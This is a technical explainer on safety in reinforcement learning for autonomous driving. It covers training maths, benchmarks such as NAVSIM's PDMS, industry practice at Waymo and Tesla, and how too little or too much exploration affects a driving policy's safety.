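# Safety requirements for reinforcement learning in autonomous driving: exploration and rare events

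## How a driving policy is trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what followed, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. In autonomous driving, developers mostly apply it to the part of the software that decides where the car goes next and how fast. The learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does next is called the *policy*. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy things that recordings of human driving hardly contain, such as how to recover from its own mistakes. It also creates a safety problem, because the policy learns only from the actions it has tried and the traffic it has met in training. A car on public roads will sooner or later need an action it has never tried or face a situation it has never met.

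### One step at a junction

A policy might control a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Perhaps ten times a second, the policy receives an observation of the car's speed and position, its route, and the distance and speed of oncoming vehicles. It then selects an action, such as accelerating gently into the junction. A simulator moves the scene forward by a tenth of a second and returns a new observation and a *reward*, the number that the training program gives the agent (the policy in control of its car) for what happened after the action. Progress might raise the reward a little, forcing another driver to brake might lower it, and a collision would lower it a lot. The cycle repeats until the turn is over. One such run through a scenario, recorded for learning or testing, is a *rollout*.

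*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formalism. The world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the probability of each possible next state depends on both. Strictly speaking, driving is a "partially observable" problem, because a car never observes the whole state. For example, the state includes a cyclist hidden behind a parked van, whom the car cannot observe.

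Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest *expected return*:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and the sum is the return of one rollout. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over all rollouts that the policy $\pi$ would produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and a small change in it can have a large effect. If a collision carries a penalty of 100 points and lies three seconds, or thirty steps, ahead, it counts for about 74 points in the present decision when $\gamma=0.99$ but only about 4 when $\gamma=0.9$.

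The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate it. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 papers that use the open-source driving simulator CARLA, and they give a simple way to turn a value estimate into a verdict on a single action:

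$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

This is the *advantage*, or how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation. In an invented example, the critic rates the waiting car's position at 2.0. The car edges forward, earns a reward of 0.1 and reaches a position that the critic rates at 2.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the advantage is about 0.58, so the update makes edging forward more likely in similar situations. If an oncoming driver had braked hard, with a reward of −1 and a new position rated at 1.5, the advantage would have been about −1.5 and the update would have made edging forward less likely.

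An update based on a single step is noisy, so the training program averages the update over many steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common algorithms in this literature, also limits how far each batch of experience can move the policy. Once a well-scored action has become 10 or 20 per cent more likely than it was under the old policy, depending on the setting, raising its probability further does not increase the PPO objective.

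### Where new actions come from

*Exploitation* is taking the action the policy currently rates best, and *exploration* is trying a different one to find out what it leads to. If the car at the junction has only ever turned when the road was empty, its estimate of what happens when it turns into a six-second gap is not based on experience, and won't be until it tries one.

The oldest source of exploration is randomness. When there are only a few possible actions, such as wait, creep or go, the program can replace the best-rated action with a random one a small fraction of the time. For continuous steering and acceleration, it can add noise to the policy's output. Delavari and colleagues describe a form of noise in which each disturbance resembles the one before it. This suits a heavy vehicle like a car, which would barely respond to independent disturbances that cancel out within half a second.

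PPO trains a policy that samples each action from a set of probabilities, so its choices vary somewhat. This variety tends to shrink as training goes on, so programmers often add an *entropy bonus*, a small extra score that grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the available actions.

A newer approach samples several complete trajectories for the same scene and compares them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that most current reinforcement learning methods for refining driving policies work this way. The approach comes from language model training, where it is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A trajectory's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and the method needs no critic network. If four attempts at the left turn score 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and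 0, their mean is 0.6. The update makes the first two more likely, leaves the third roughly unchanged and makes the fourth less likely. A manoeuvre that the policy did not sample has no effect on the update.

### Imitation first, then reinforcement in simulation

A policy trained from scratch would crash at the junction many times before it made a decent turn by chance. Developers usually avoid most of these crashes by first using *imitation learning*, which trains the policy to copy recorded human or expert driving, and then refining the policy with reinforcement learning.

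Yang and colleagues give two reasons why copying expert drivers is not enough. First, small errors accumulate. A car that drifts slightly from the lane centre reaches a position the experts seldom occupied, so the policy has few examples of how to get back, and the car may drift further until it leaves the road. Second, closeness to a human trajectory is a poor measure of quality. Two plans can be equally far from the recorded one even if one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason, but a reward can score them differently. Many methods also penalise the policy for straying far from its imitation-trained starting point, which preserves the skills it has already learned but limits what it will try.

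According to a Substack post by kashyap7x, World Engine, a system from the research group OpenDriveLab, reconstructs driving scenes from logs, trains a base policy by imitation, generates dangerous interactions such as cut-ins, and uses them for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy then drove 200 kilometres in the real world. This shows that a policy trained this way can drive outside the simulator, but the distance is far too short to estimate its crash rate.

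The trial and error happens in simulation because mistakes on the road would have real consequences. Learning by interaction also often needs very large amounts of experience, as Li and colleagues note, and a simulator can replay the same left turn thousands of times with small variations. Offline reinforcement learning instead works entirely from a fixed set of recorded driving. This removes the danger of live trials, but the program cannot test what an unrecorded action would have led to, so its value estimates for those actions become unreliable. Simulation has a drawback too, since the policy adapts to the simulator's traffic and physics whether or not they match the road.

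### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

In the simplest simulation, the other vehicles repeat what they did in a recording. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, an August 2026 post by the driverless taxi operator Waymo, compares this to stepping into a video replay. The surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the tested car. At the junction, the oncoming vehicle will hold its recorded speed even if the tested car pulls out in front of it. Replay can therefore produce a collision that a real driver would have braked to avoid. It can also miss problems that the tested car would have caused, such as when its hesitant start makes the other driver hesitate too.

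In *closed-loop simulation*, the other traffic reacts to the tested car, and the policy keeps making new decisions as the scene changes. Trial and error requires this because the policy must learn the consequences of its own actions. The realism of those consequences depends on how well the developers have modelled other road users, which remains difficult.

Much published research nevertheless reports results from a test that lies nearer to replay. In the benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024), the policy receives real sensor data from one moment and commits itself to a four-second plan. A simplified simulation carries out that plan while everyone else follows the recording. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, named after the rule-based planner from which the scoring function comes:

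$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Every term runs from 0 to 1. NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. A failure on either normally sets the whole score to zero, though hitting a static object only halves it. EP measures progress along the route against what a reference planner could safely achieve. TTC, time to collision, drops to zero if the car would hit something too soon at its current speed and heading. C is comfort, judged by acceleration and jerk. A clean left turn with 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 0.92, while the same turn with a near miss scores 0.50. The benchmark averages scores over scenes, and many papers, including *ReactDrive* (2026), multiply the result by 100.

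PDMS is an improvement on measuring distance from a human trajectory, and the benchmark's designers removed the easy scenes. On the remaining scenes, a dummy driver that holds its speed and heading scores 22, while human drivers score 95. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that PDMS rates one proposed trajectory against a fixed future, which is different from driving for a long time among traffic that responds. The score also ignores certain collisions in which the tested car is not at fault, including some where that car is standing still, so a car that stopped halfway across the oncoming lane and was struck there might escape the penalty. The original formula leaves out traffic lights. A later version, NAVSIM v2, adds them, along with a second stage whose starting point depends on what the policy did in the first. Averaging can also hide serious failures, since a policy with a perfect score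 in 99 scenes and a fatal collision in the hundredth receives 99.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the published results of eight methods on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The methods' ranking by PDMS on NAVSIM agreed closely with their ranking on Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The collision term alone correlated at only 0.45, and SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, where traffic reacts. The sample is small, however, and the collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Bench2Drive also deducts points for slow driving, which Wang and colleagues blame for SafeDrive's fall. The agreement between the rankings therefore partly reflects progress, and it is weak evidence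 that PDMS can rank policies by safety.

Yang and colleagues report that some researchers use PDMS directly as the training reward. For a policy trained this way, a high PDMS is mainly evidence that the optimisation worked.

### Which companies train this way

Waymo has given the fullest public description of training by an operator of driverless cars. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, it describes three systems built on one large model. The Driver produces the car's behaviour, the Simulator generates worlds for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic evaluates the driving and identifies problems. This Critic is broader than the value-estimating network described above. Waymo first trains large "teacher" versions, then transfers their abilities to smaller "student" models that can run in a vehicle.

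Two learning loops connect the systems. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data and tests the revised Driver in the Simulator before release. According to the August 2026 post, the Critic checks legal compliance, smoothness and comfort as well as safety, and examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. A separate onboard validation layer checks the Driver's plans.

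By August 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so the subject concerns vehicles already in traffic. It is harder to establish what reinforcement learning contributes to their behaviour, because Waymo does not name the algorithm, give the reward function or compare a Driver trained with the inner loop to one trained without it in either post.

Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of its Full Self-Driving software, which Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reproduced in April 2026, list an upgraded "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training. Tesla attributes better handling of small animals to harder training examples and added rewards for "proactive safety", and better handling of traffic lights to difficult examples collected from customers' cars. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European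 regulators, Tesla describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". The two descriptions are consistent if Tesla follows the usual practice of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, though it does not state the order on that page. According to a second-hand summary, attributed to Sawyer Merritt, of a Tesla talk in October 2025, the reinforcement learning takes place in a learned simulator that generates video for eight cameras.

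By June 2026, about 1.3 million Teslas could run the supervised version, which requires an attentive human driver, according to *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), an account of another company talk published on the Chinese portal Sina. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service. In *让人类交出方向盘* (2026), the Chinese outlet TMTPost counted 476 robotaxis registered in Texas in September 2026. Tesla's claims about results need more caution than its claims about method. In November 2026, it announced a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions for version 15, but Nedelea pointed out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gave no starting figure.

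More technical detail is available about Nvidia's work. Its driving model Alpamayo-R1 produces a written explanation with each manoeuvre, and Yang and colleagues report that its reward penalises explanations that do not match what the car then does. They also cite a response time of 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough to matter for use in a vehicle but is not evidence of safe driving.

A company that trains a driving policy in a simulator is not necessarily using reinforcement learning. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driver-assistance company comma.ai trains a policy in simulations built from real driving data. One of these simulations is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how a scene will unfold after a given action. The policy practises in situations that result from its own actions, but the training signal in such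 a set-up can be either a reward or an expert's correction.

The evidence that Waymo and Tesla use reinforcement learning comes from the companies themselves, and their descriptions leave out most of what an outsider would need to evaluate that use. Miles driven and benchmark scores do not supply the missing information, because evaluating any policy trained by trial and error requires knowing which actions the agent has tried and which situations it has encountered.

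## Why too little exploration hides safer strategies

A policy can score well in training and still miss a safer way to drive. Training may never have included the safer way, or may have included the risky one too few times for its danger to appear. An invented example shows how both happen and is also used to test proposed remedies.

### A crossing behind a parked van

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. A parked van hides the pavement, so the car cannot observe whether someone is about to step out. If the car keeps its speed, it earns 10 points for a quick pass, but it hits someone once in 100 passes. If it brakes for a second and a half before it reaches the van, it passes at about 34 km/h and earns only 8 points, but it hits someone once in 2,000 passes. A crash costs 1,000 points. The true value of each strategy is its average result per pass:

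$$V_{\text{speed}}=10-\frac{1000}{100}=0\qquad V_{\text{slow}}=8-\frac{1000}{2000}=7.5$$

Slowing early is far better, but the agent does not have access to the crash rates and can only average its own results. After 20 passes at speed, the probability that it has had no crash is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. It then estimates the value of keeping speed at 10 and ranks it above slowing, even if it has also tried slowing and estimated that at 8. In the other 18 per cent of cases, it has crashed at least once and its estimate for keeping speed is −40 or lower, so 20 passes cannot produce an estimate near the true value of 0.

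More practice would correct the overestimate, because an agent that keeps choosing speed also keeps collecting evidence about it. The probability of a clean record falls to 37 per cent after 100 passes and below 1 per cent after 500. The overestimate remains if training ends first, or if hidden crossings make up only a tiny part of the training scenes.

An underestimate is harder to correct. If the car crashes the first time it passes the van slowly, the agent rates slowing at −992. If the agent then always takes the best-rated action, without exploring, it will never slow down at this crossing again and never learn that the crash was bad luck.

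Even a crash at speed helps only if the agent has a better strategy to switch to. If it has never completed a slow pass, it has no experience that would lead it to choose one.

### Why random braking rarely becomes a slowdown

Suppose the policy chooses among three actions, accelerate, hold and brake, ten times a second. It currently rates holding speed best, and the training program replaces its choice with a random action 10 per cent of the time. The chance of braking at any one step is then 1 in 30. A slowdown of a second and a half needs fifteen brake choices in a row:

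$$\left(\frac{0.1}{3}\right)^{15}\approx 7\times10^{-23}$$

A simulator that ran a billion passes a second would need some 450,000 years to produce one such slowdown on average.

This calculation holds only if a half-finished slowdown earns no reward. If the reward includes a small bonus for lower speed near a hidden pavement, braking once already earns some reward, and random choice produces this about every three seconds. The policy can then learn to brake once, then twice, and build up to the whole manoeuvre. Without such a bonus, a car that brakes for half a second loses time and still arrives too fast to stop. The difficulty of discovering a manoeuvre therefore depends on both the reward and the amount of randomness.

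Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, attributed the difficulty to a lack of persistence. In one of their illustrations, an agent's current policy moves it straight down from the top of an empty grid. Even when random moves replace up to half of the policy's choices, the agent hardly ever leaves a narrow band around that path, because the chance of moving consistently in another direction shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

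Their remedy is to repeat a randomly chosen action for a random number of steps, which makes a long enough brake at the crossing much more likely. If the probability of a repeat lasting $n$ steps is proportional to $1/n^2$, the chance that such a brake begins at a given moment is about 1 in 700. However, *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that drawing the durations from one fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks. It got higher returns by making the duration depend on how unfamiliar the current state was.

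### How imitation narrows what the policy tries

GRPO samples whole trajectories, so it can draw a four-second plan that includes the slowdown as a single sample, without needing fifteen coincidences. But the policy must still give that plan a reasonable probability, and after imitation learning it often does not.

In *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how little variety remains in the trajectories of driving models built on vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. For each scene, they sampled eight four-second trajectories and measured the distance between the endpoints, the distance from the best endpoint to the human driver's, and the trajectories' PDMS. They compared Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model they trained to drive by imitation; ReCogDrive, an earlier driving model; and Curious-VLA, their own system.

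| Model and training | Average distance between endpoints | Best endpoint's distance from the human's | Mean PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, imitation | 0.20 m | 1.05 m | 90.69 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.33 m | 0.62 m | 90.95 |
| Curious-VLA, imitation on varied data | 0.80 m | 1.08 m | 91.31 |
| Curious-VLA, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1.42 m | 0.55 m | 91.55 |

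Eight plans from the Qwen model end, on average, 20 centimetres apart. At the hidden crossing, after four seconds, a car that slows early is about 15 metres behind one that keeps its speed. A policy with a spread of 20 centimetres there will almost never sample the plan that slows early. Even the 1.42-metre spread in the last row is small next to 15 metres, although an average over many scenes can hide a few with a much wider spread. From the first row to the last, the spread grows sevenfold while the PDMS rises by less than one point, so a high score is poor evidence that a policy has searched widely.

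Chen and colleagues give two reasons why imitation has this effect. First, these models write out coordinates as text, and the usual training loss treats every wrong token as equally wrong. If the human's coordinate was 31.5, the loss does not reliably penalise 31.4 less than 21.4, so the policy learns to concentrate probability on the one recorded trajectory instead of spreading it over similar ones. Second, positions four seconds ahead vary far more than positions half a second ahead, so errors in the distant positions dominate the loss, and the policy learns little about variations in the first moments of a manoeuvre.

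### When all the samples score alike

A narrow policy then starves the reinforcement learning that follows. The cause lies in the GRPO advantage, which measures each score $R_i$ against its group's mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R+\xi}$$

The tiny constant $\xi$ only prevents division by zero. If every trajectory in the group scores the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. Chen and colleagues call this advantage collapse.

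To estimate how often it happens, they simplify each rollout to a success, with probability $p$, or a failure. A group of $G$ rollouts then has identical outcomes with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 92 per cent when the success rate is $p=0.99$ and under 1 per cent when $p=0.5$. The signal is strongest when the policy fails half the time and almost disappears when it rarely fails.

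A car that keeps its speed at the hidden crossing succeeds with probability $p=0.99$, so 92 per cent of its groups of eight contain no crash. The true share could be higher, because the formula assumes that the eight outcomes are independent. In a replayed scene, the pedestrian is behind the van in either all eight attempts or none, so eight nearly identical plans will tend to crash together or pass together.

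If all eight plans in a group kept their speed and one crashed, the policy would not learn to slow down either. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the push away from the plan that crashed cancels the push towards the seven that did not, and slowing, which no plan in the group included, becomes no more likely.

Near-ties cause a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If four plans score 0.920, 0.920, 0.920 and 0.921, the last gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if it had been the only one of the four to avoid a crash. *NoRD* (2026) attributes GRPO's small improvement of a weak driving policy, from 76.66 to only 77.18 PDMS, to a bias from this normalisation. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which adjusts the normalisation, brought significant gains, and Yang and colleagues list the finished model at 85.6.

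Reinforcement learning can also narrow a policy that started out varied. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) showed this in a small experiment unrelated to driving, with three equally correct answers. Training with GRPO sampled the likelier answers more often and therefore reinforced them more often. Eventually the other answers were almost never sampled, so their probabilities could not recover. The share of correct answers stayed high. The same could happen at the crossing, where keeping speed and slowing both succeed on nearly every pass. If keeping speed starts out more likely, training may eliminate slowing from the policy before the first crash occurs.

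Chen and colleagues also recorded a much more severe failure. Their imitation-trained policy scored 87.6 PDMS. When they continued training it by reinforcement learning on scenes chosen by difficulty, the score fell to 35.2. Training on random scenes or on the full training set caused a similar drop. Their full method reached 90.3.

The paper attributes the collapse to scenes with zero advantage, but vanishing advantages alone would leave a policy roughly where it was, not lower its score by 52 points. The sub-scores suggest a further cause. In the collapsed policy, progress rose to 94.9, against 88.5 for the full method, while the score for staying on the drivable area fell to 43.7. When eight plans are all safe, progress is almost the only part of PDMS that still differs among them, so the normalised advantage pushes the policy at full strength towards the faster plans. If that continues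 until all eight leave the road, they tie at zero and the reward no longer pushes the policy back. This explanation is inferred from the sub-scores and would need its own experiment. If it is right, too little variety can make a policy more dangerous as well as slower to improve.

### Widening the search

Curious-VLA broadens exploration in both stages of training. For the imitation stage, Chen and colleagues used ReCogDrive to generate alternative trajectories for recorded scenes. They varied how the car carried out its manoeuvre and, in 12,000 difficult scenes, also changed the manoeuvre itself, for example from going straight to turning left. They discarded alternatives that were unsafe or too close to the human driver's trajectory. This left 39,000 new examples in addition to the original 103,000.

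Adding the new data alone lowered PDMS from 85.6 to 85.2. Adding the data and also rescaling the positions at each time step, so that near and distant positions counted equally in training, raised PDMS to 87.6.

For reinforcement learning, the method runs the current policy many times through each scene, estimates $p$, and keeps only scenes where $p^G+(1-p)^G$ is small. This left 6,000 scenes in the first round, 3,000 in the second and 1,000 in the third. PDMS was 89.6 after one round and 90.1 after three. Reshaping the reward to widen the differences among good plans added the last 0.2.

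These fixes raise the benchmark score, but they probably would not find the slow pass. In a recording where nobody steps out, keeping speed scores 1.0 on PDMS if the reference planner also keeps its speed. The slow pass covers only 74 per cent of the distance and scores about 0.89. Chen and colleagues kept a generated trajectory only if it scored above 0.95 and at least as well as the human's, so their filter would discard the slow pass. The reshaped reward would also lower its score, because it treats a progress of 0.74 as 0.49.

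The scene filter sensibly removes scenes in which the policy always succeeds, but it also removes scenes in which the policy always fails, where it most needs an alternative. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) addresses this second case. GRPO can still rank the sampled plans when all of them are poor, but the best of eight bad plans may not lead towards a good one. *FIRE-VLA* therefore keeps GRPO for every group of plans and selectively adds corrective information that the policy does not have when it drives.

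#### Paying for novelty

Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, reward unfamiliar plans directly. Their driving model also works as a world model. Given a proposed trajectory, it predicts the camera images and depth maps that the car would record along the way. Because it has learned only from expert driving, its predictions are confident for familiar manoeuvres and uncertain for unfamiliar ones. Sheng and colleagues convert this uncertainty into a novelty bonus $b_i$ between 0 and 1 and add it to the reward:

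$$R_i=\begin{cases}\text{PDMS}_i+\lambda b_i & \text{if } \text{PDMS}_i>\delta\\ \text{PDMS}_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus and $\delta$ is a safety threshold. The threshold prevents plans that are novel but unsafe, such as driving into a wall, from receiving the bonus.

Reinforcement learning with PDMS alone raised the model's score from 88.50 to 90.19, while the novelty bonus alone raised it to 88.53. Combining the two gave 90.25, 90.21, 90.22 and 90.36 with thresholds of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The lower thresholds made little difference because about 99 per cent of the sampled plans already scored above 0.6. Without repeated training runs, the best setting's gain of 0.17 points over PDMS alone is weak evidence for the bonus.

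The kind of novelty matters more for safety than the size of the gain. Sheng and colleagues altered the expert's trajectory in 1,000 scenes of straight driving. Changing the direction earned an average bonus of 0.29, while changing the speed along nearly the same path earned 0.04, even though it moved the car further from the expert's positions. They consider this correct, since a car on the same path is doing little that is new. But at the hidden crossing, the safer strategy is to change speed on the same path. That would earn almost no bonus, and its PDMS of 0.89 would also fall just below the 0.9 threshold.

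#### Choosing what to compare

Variety also depends on which plans the training program compares. In *DiffusionDriveV2*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a planner that starts from typical trajectories, each representing an intention such as turning right or going straight, and produces variations of each. They argue that if the program compared all the variations with one another, the policy would drift towards the most common intention and lose the rest. In a shortened training run, comparing plans only within the same intention raised PDMS from 89.2 to 90.1.

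But they also warn that this can reward a crash. Suppose three plans stay in the lane and score 1.0, 1.0 and 0.89, with the slow pass scoring 0.89. Three others swing out around the van and score 0, 0 and 0.2. The plan that scores 0.2 scrapes a parked car, and the other two do worse. Within their own groups, the slow pass gets an advantage of about −1.4 and the scrape gets about +1.4, so the update would discourage the safe plan and encourage the collision.

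Zou and colleagues' correction gives every colliding plan an advantage of −1 and raises all other negative advantages to zero:

$$A^{\text{trunc}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the plan collides}\\ \max(0,A) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With this rule, the collision sub-score rose from 97.7 to 98.1. The slow pass would no longer count as a mistake, but nothing would encourage it.

The planner from Zou and colleagues also explores in a way that suits the crossing. It multiplies the whole trajectory by one random factor lengthwise and another sideways, which avoids the jagged path produced by adding independent noise to each point. A lengthwise factor of 0.74 turns a full-speed plan into a smooth, slower one in a single draw.

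Reinforcement learning still reduced the planner's diversity score from 42.3 to 30.3, while the average PDMS of its ten best-ranked plans out of twenty rose from 75.3 to 84.4. Much of the lost variety presumably consisted of bad plans, so a diversity score means little without a measure of quality.

### How to detect too little exploration

One sign of too little exploration in training logs is a high share of groups in which all samples score the same. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tracked this share for a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Over 500 training steps, the average reward rose from −2.75 to +2.75, and the share of groups without any variation reached 100 per cent. By then the model could learn nothing more from the reward, whether the eight answers in a group were all right or all wrong. The paper proposes continuous rewards or extra weight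 for safety-critical questions. However, extra weight would leave the scores within a group equal, because it multiplies eight identical scores by the same number.

Another check is to sample many plans, keep the best one and see how its score rises with the number of samples. If the best plan scores much higher than a typical one, the policy already samples good plans and needs to choose them more often. If the score soon stops rising, the policy isn't sampling the better plans. Curious-VLA shows the first pattern, scoring 90.3 with a single plan and 94.8 with the best of six.

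*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this ceiling in other planners, using a Waymo data set in which human raters score trajectories. Even the best of 128 samples from competitive imitation-trained planners scored below the human driver's 8.13. Sampling across eight driving intentions raised the best-of-128 score to 9.14. When reinforcement learning then compared plans from all eight intentions, the score on unseen scenes rose from 7.681 to 8.211. Every version restricted to one intention peaked lower and declined by the end of training.

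The amount of variety one finds also depends on where in the system one measures it. Chen and colleagues tested DiffusionDrive, the predecessor of Zou and colleagues' planner. DiffusionDrive proposes twenty trajectories and selects one. The proposals ended 1.18 metres apart on average, but the trajectories it selected in repeated runs ended only 8 centimetres apart.

All of these checks look at what the policy samples in given scenes. They do not show which situations it has met. Mirzarazi (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Brunel University, proposed an Exploration Metric for that purpose. The method divides each quantity that describes the state into intervals, so that every combination of intervals forms a cell, and records which actions the agent has tried in each cell:

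$$\text{EM}=\frac{\text{cell-action pairs tried at least once}}{\text{number of actions}\times\text{number of cells}}\times100\%$$

For example, Mirzarazi describes a car's state by its distance to an obstacle, from 0 to 200 metres in 1-metre steps, and its speed, from 0 to 100 km/h in 1 km/h steps. This gives 20,000 cells. A second version of the metric counts only the cells the agent has visited.

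The thesis applies the metric to a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing left or right. Dividing four quantities into ten intervals each gave 10,000 cells. After 10 million steps, the agent had tried only 3.4 per cent of the possible pairs of cell and action. It had visited about 370 cells, one of them more than 170,000 times, and had tried nearly 96 per cent of the actions within the cells it visited.

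Mirzarazi then changed the training program to choose random actions, where possible, from those the agent had not yet tried in that cell. This raised the total only to 3.46 per cent. The agent tried new actions in places it already reached, but reaching a new place usually takes a sequence of actions, as the slowdown does.

The 3.4 per cent figure probably overstates how poorly the agent explored. An agent that balances the pole well does not need to visit states in which the pole is falling over. The grid may also contain an error. The published code gives the pole's angle a range from −24 to 24, which looks like degrees, while the standard simulator reports the angle in radians and ends the run at about 0.2. Unless the units were converted elsewhere, all readings fell into two of the ten angle intervals, and no agent could have visited more than a fifth of the cells.

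The first obstacle for driving is the number of cells. Adding the distance and speed of a second vehicle at the same resolution turns 20,000 cells into 400 million. At ten steps a second, a car that never visited the same cell twice would need 463 days to visit them all. A third vehicle brings the total to 8 trillion cells and the time to about 25,000 years. Coarser intervals shrink the grid but merge situations that call for different actions. Leaving out quantities can do the same. In a grid of only distance and speed, an open crossing and one hidden behind a van can fall in the same cell.

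Even a full grid would not show that the agent has learned to drive safely. One pass at speed marks "30 metres away, 50 km/h, hold speed" as tried, and 99 times out of 100 that pass teaches the agent that holding speed is safe. Braking once on each of fifteen passes can fill in fifteen pairs without the car ever completing a slowdown. A low score is also ambiguous, since a safety shield lowers it by blocking actions the car should never try. The metric is most useful for finding large empty regions in a small set of well-chosen quantities.

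If engineers suspect that a safer strategy exists, they can test for it by scripting the slow pass, running the script and the trained policy through the same hidden crossings, and comparing the average returns. If the script does better, training has missed an available strategy. In the example, the script and the policy would each need about 740 passes before the expected difference exceeded two standard errors, and some of those passes must include a pedestrian stepping out.

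## Why too much exploration makes a policy unreliable

More exploration would help a car discover the slow pass at the hidden crossing, but it also causes problems. Some of the randomness can remain in the finished policy. If the other cars in the simulator are exploring too, the traffic changes while the policy is learning from it. A wide enough search will also find behaviour that scores well but is not good driving. These problems need different remedies because, for example, reducing the randomness does not repair a faulty reward.

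### Randomness left in the policy

With an entropy bonus, the training program no longer looks for the policy with the highest expected return alone. For a single decision, it maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\tau\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the expected return after action $a$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, so it never quite stops choosing bad actions. If there are two actions, one of them worse by 1 unit, and the temperature is 0.2, the policy chooses the worse one with probability

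$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1/0.2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{5}}\approx 0.7\%$$

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds, so the chance of at least one such choice in that time is $1-0.9933^{100}$, or about 49 per cent.

A difference of 1 unit can matter a great deal. At the hidden crossing, the penalty for a crash is 1,000 units, so an action that adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash is worse by 1 unit. If such an action were always available, the noise alone would cause about one extra crash every four hours of driving. More options make this worse. With eleven alternatives, each worse by 1 unit, the policy picks one of them 7 per cent of the time, and almost certainly at least once within ten seconds.

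Many of these choices are harmless. Braking at 4 m/s² for a tenth of a second slows the car by only 1.4 km/h, and the next decision can correct it. The most dangerous choices are those that later decisions cannot correct, such as pulling out in front of oncoming traffic.

Developers can remove this noise at deployment by always taking the most probable action. This stops the random lapses, but the resulting policy differs slightly from the one that was trained. Suppose a car at a junction chooses "go" with probability 0.4 and "wait" with probability 0.6 at every step. It starts within five steps (half a second) 92 per cent of the time, but if the noise is removed, it waits for as long as the scene stays the same.

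### Habits that outlast the noise

Switching off the noise also leaves the learned values unchanged. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with an agent that walks across a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for falling, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, while a path along the far side takes 17. During training, the agent makes a random move 10 per cent of the time.

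A quarter of those random moves point towards the cliff, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall. Over the ten squares beside the cliff, this adds up to about 22 per cent. Whether the agent learns to avoid the edge depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Sutton and Barto compare two methods, which update their estimates towards different targets:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s',a)$$

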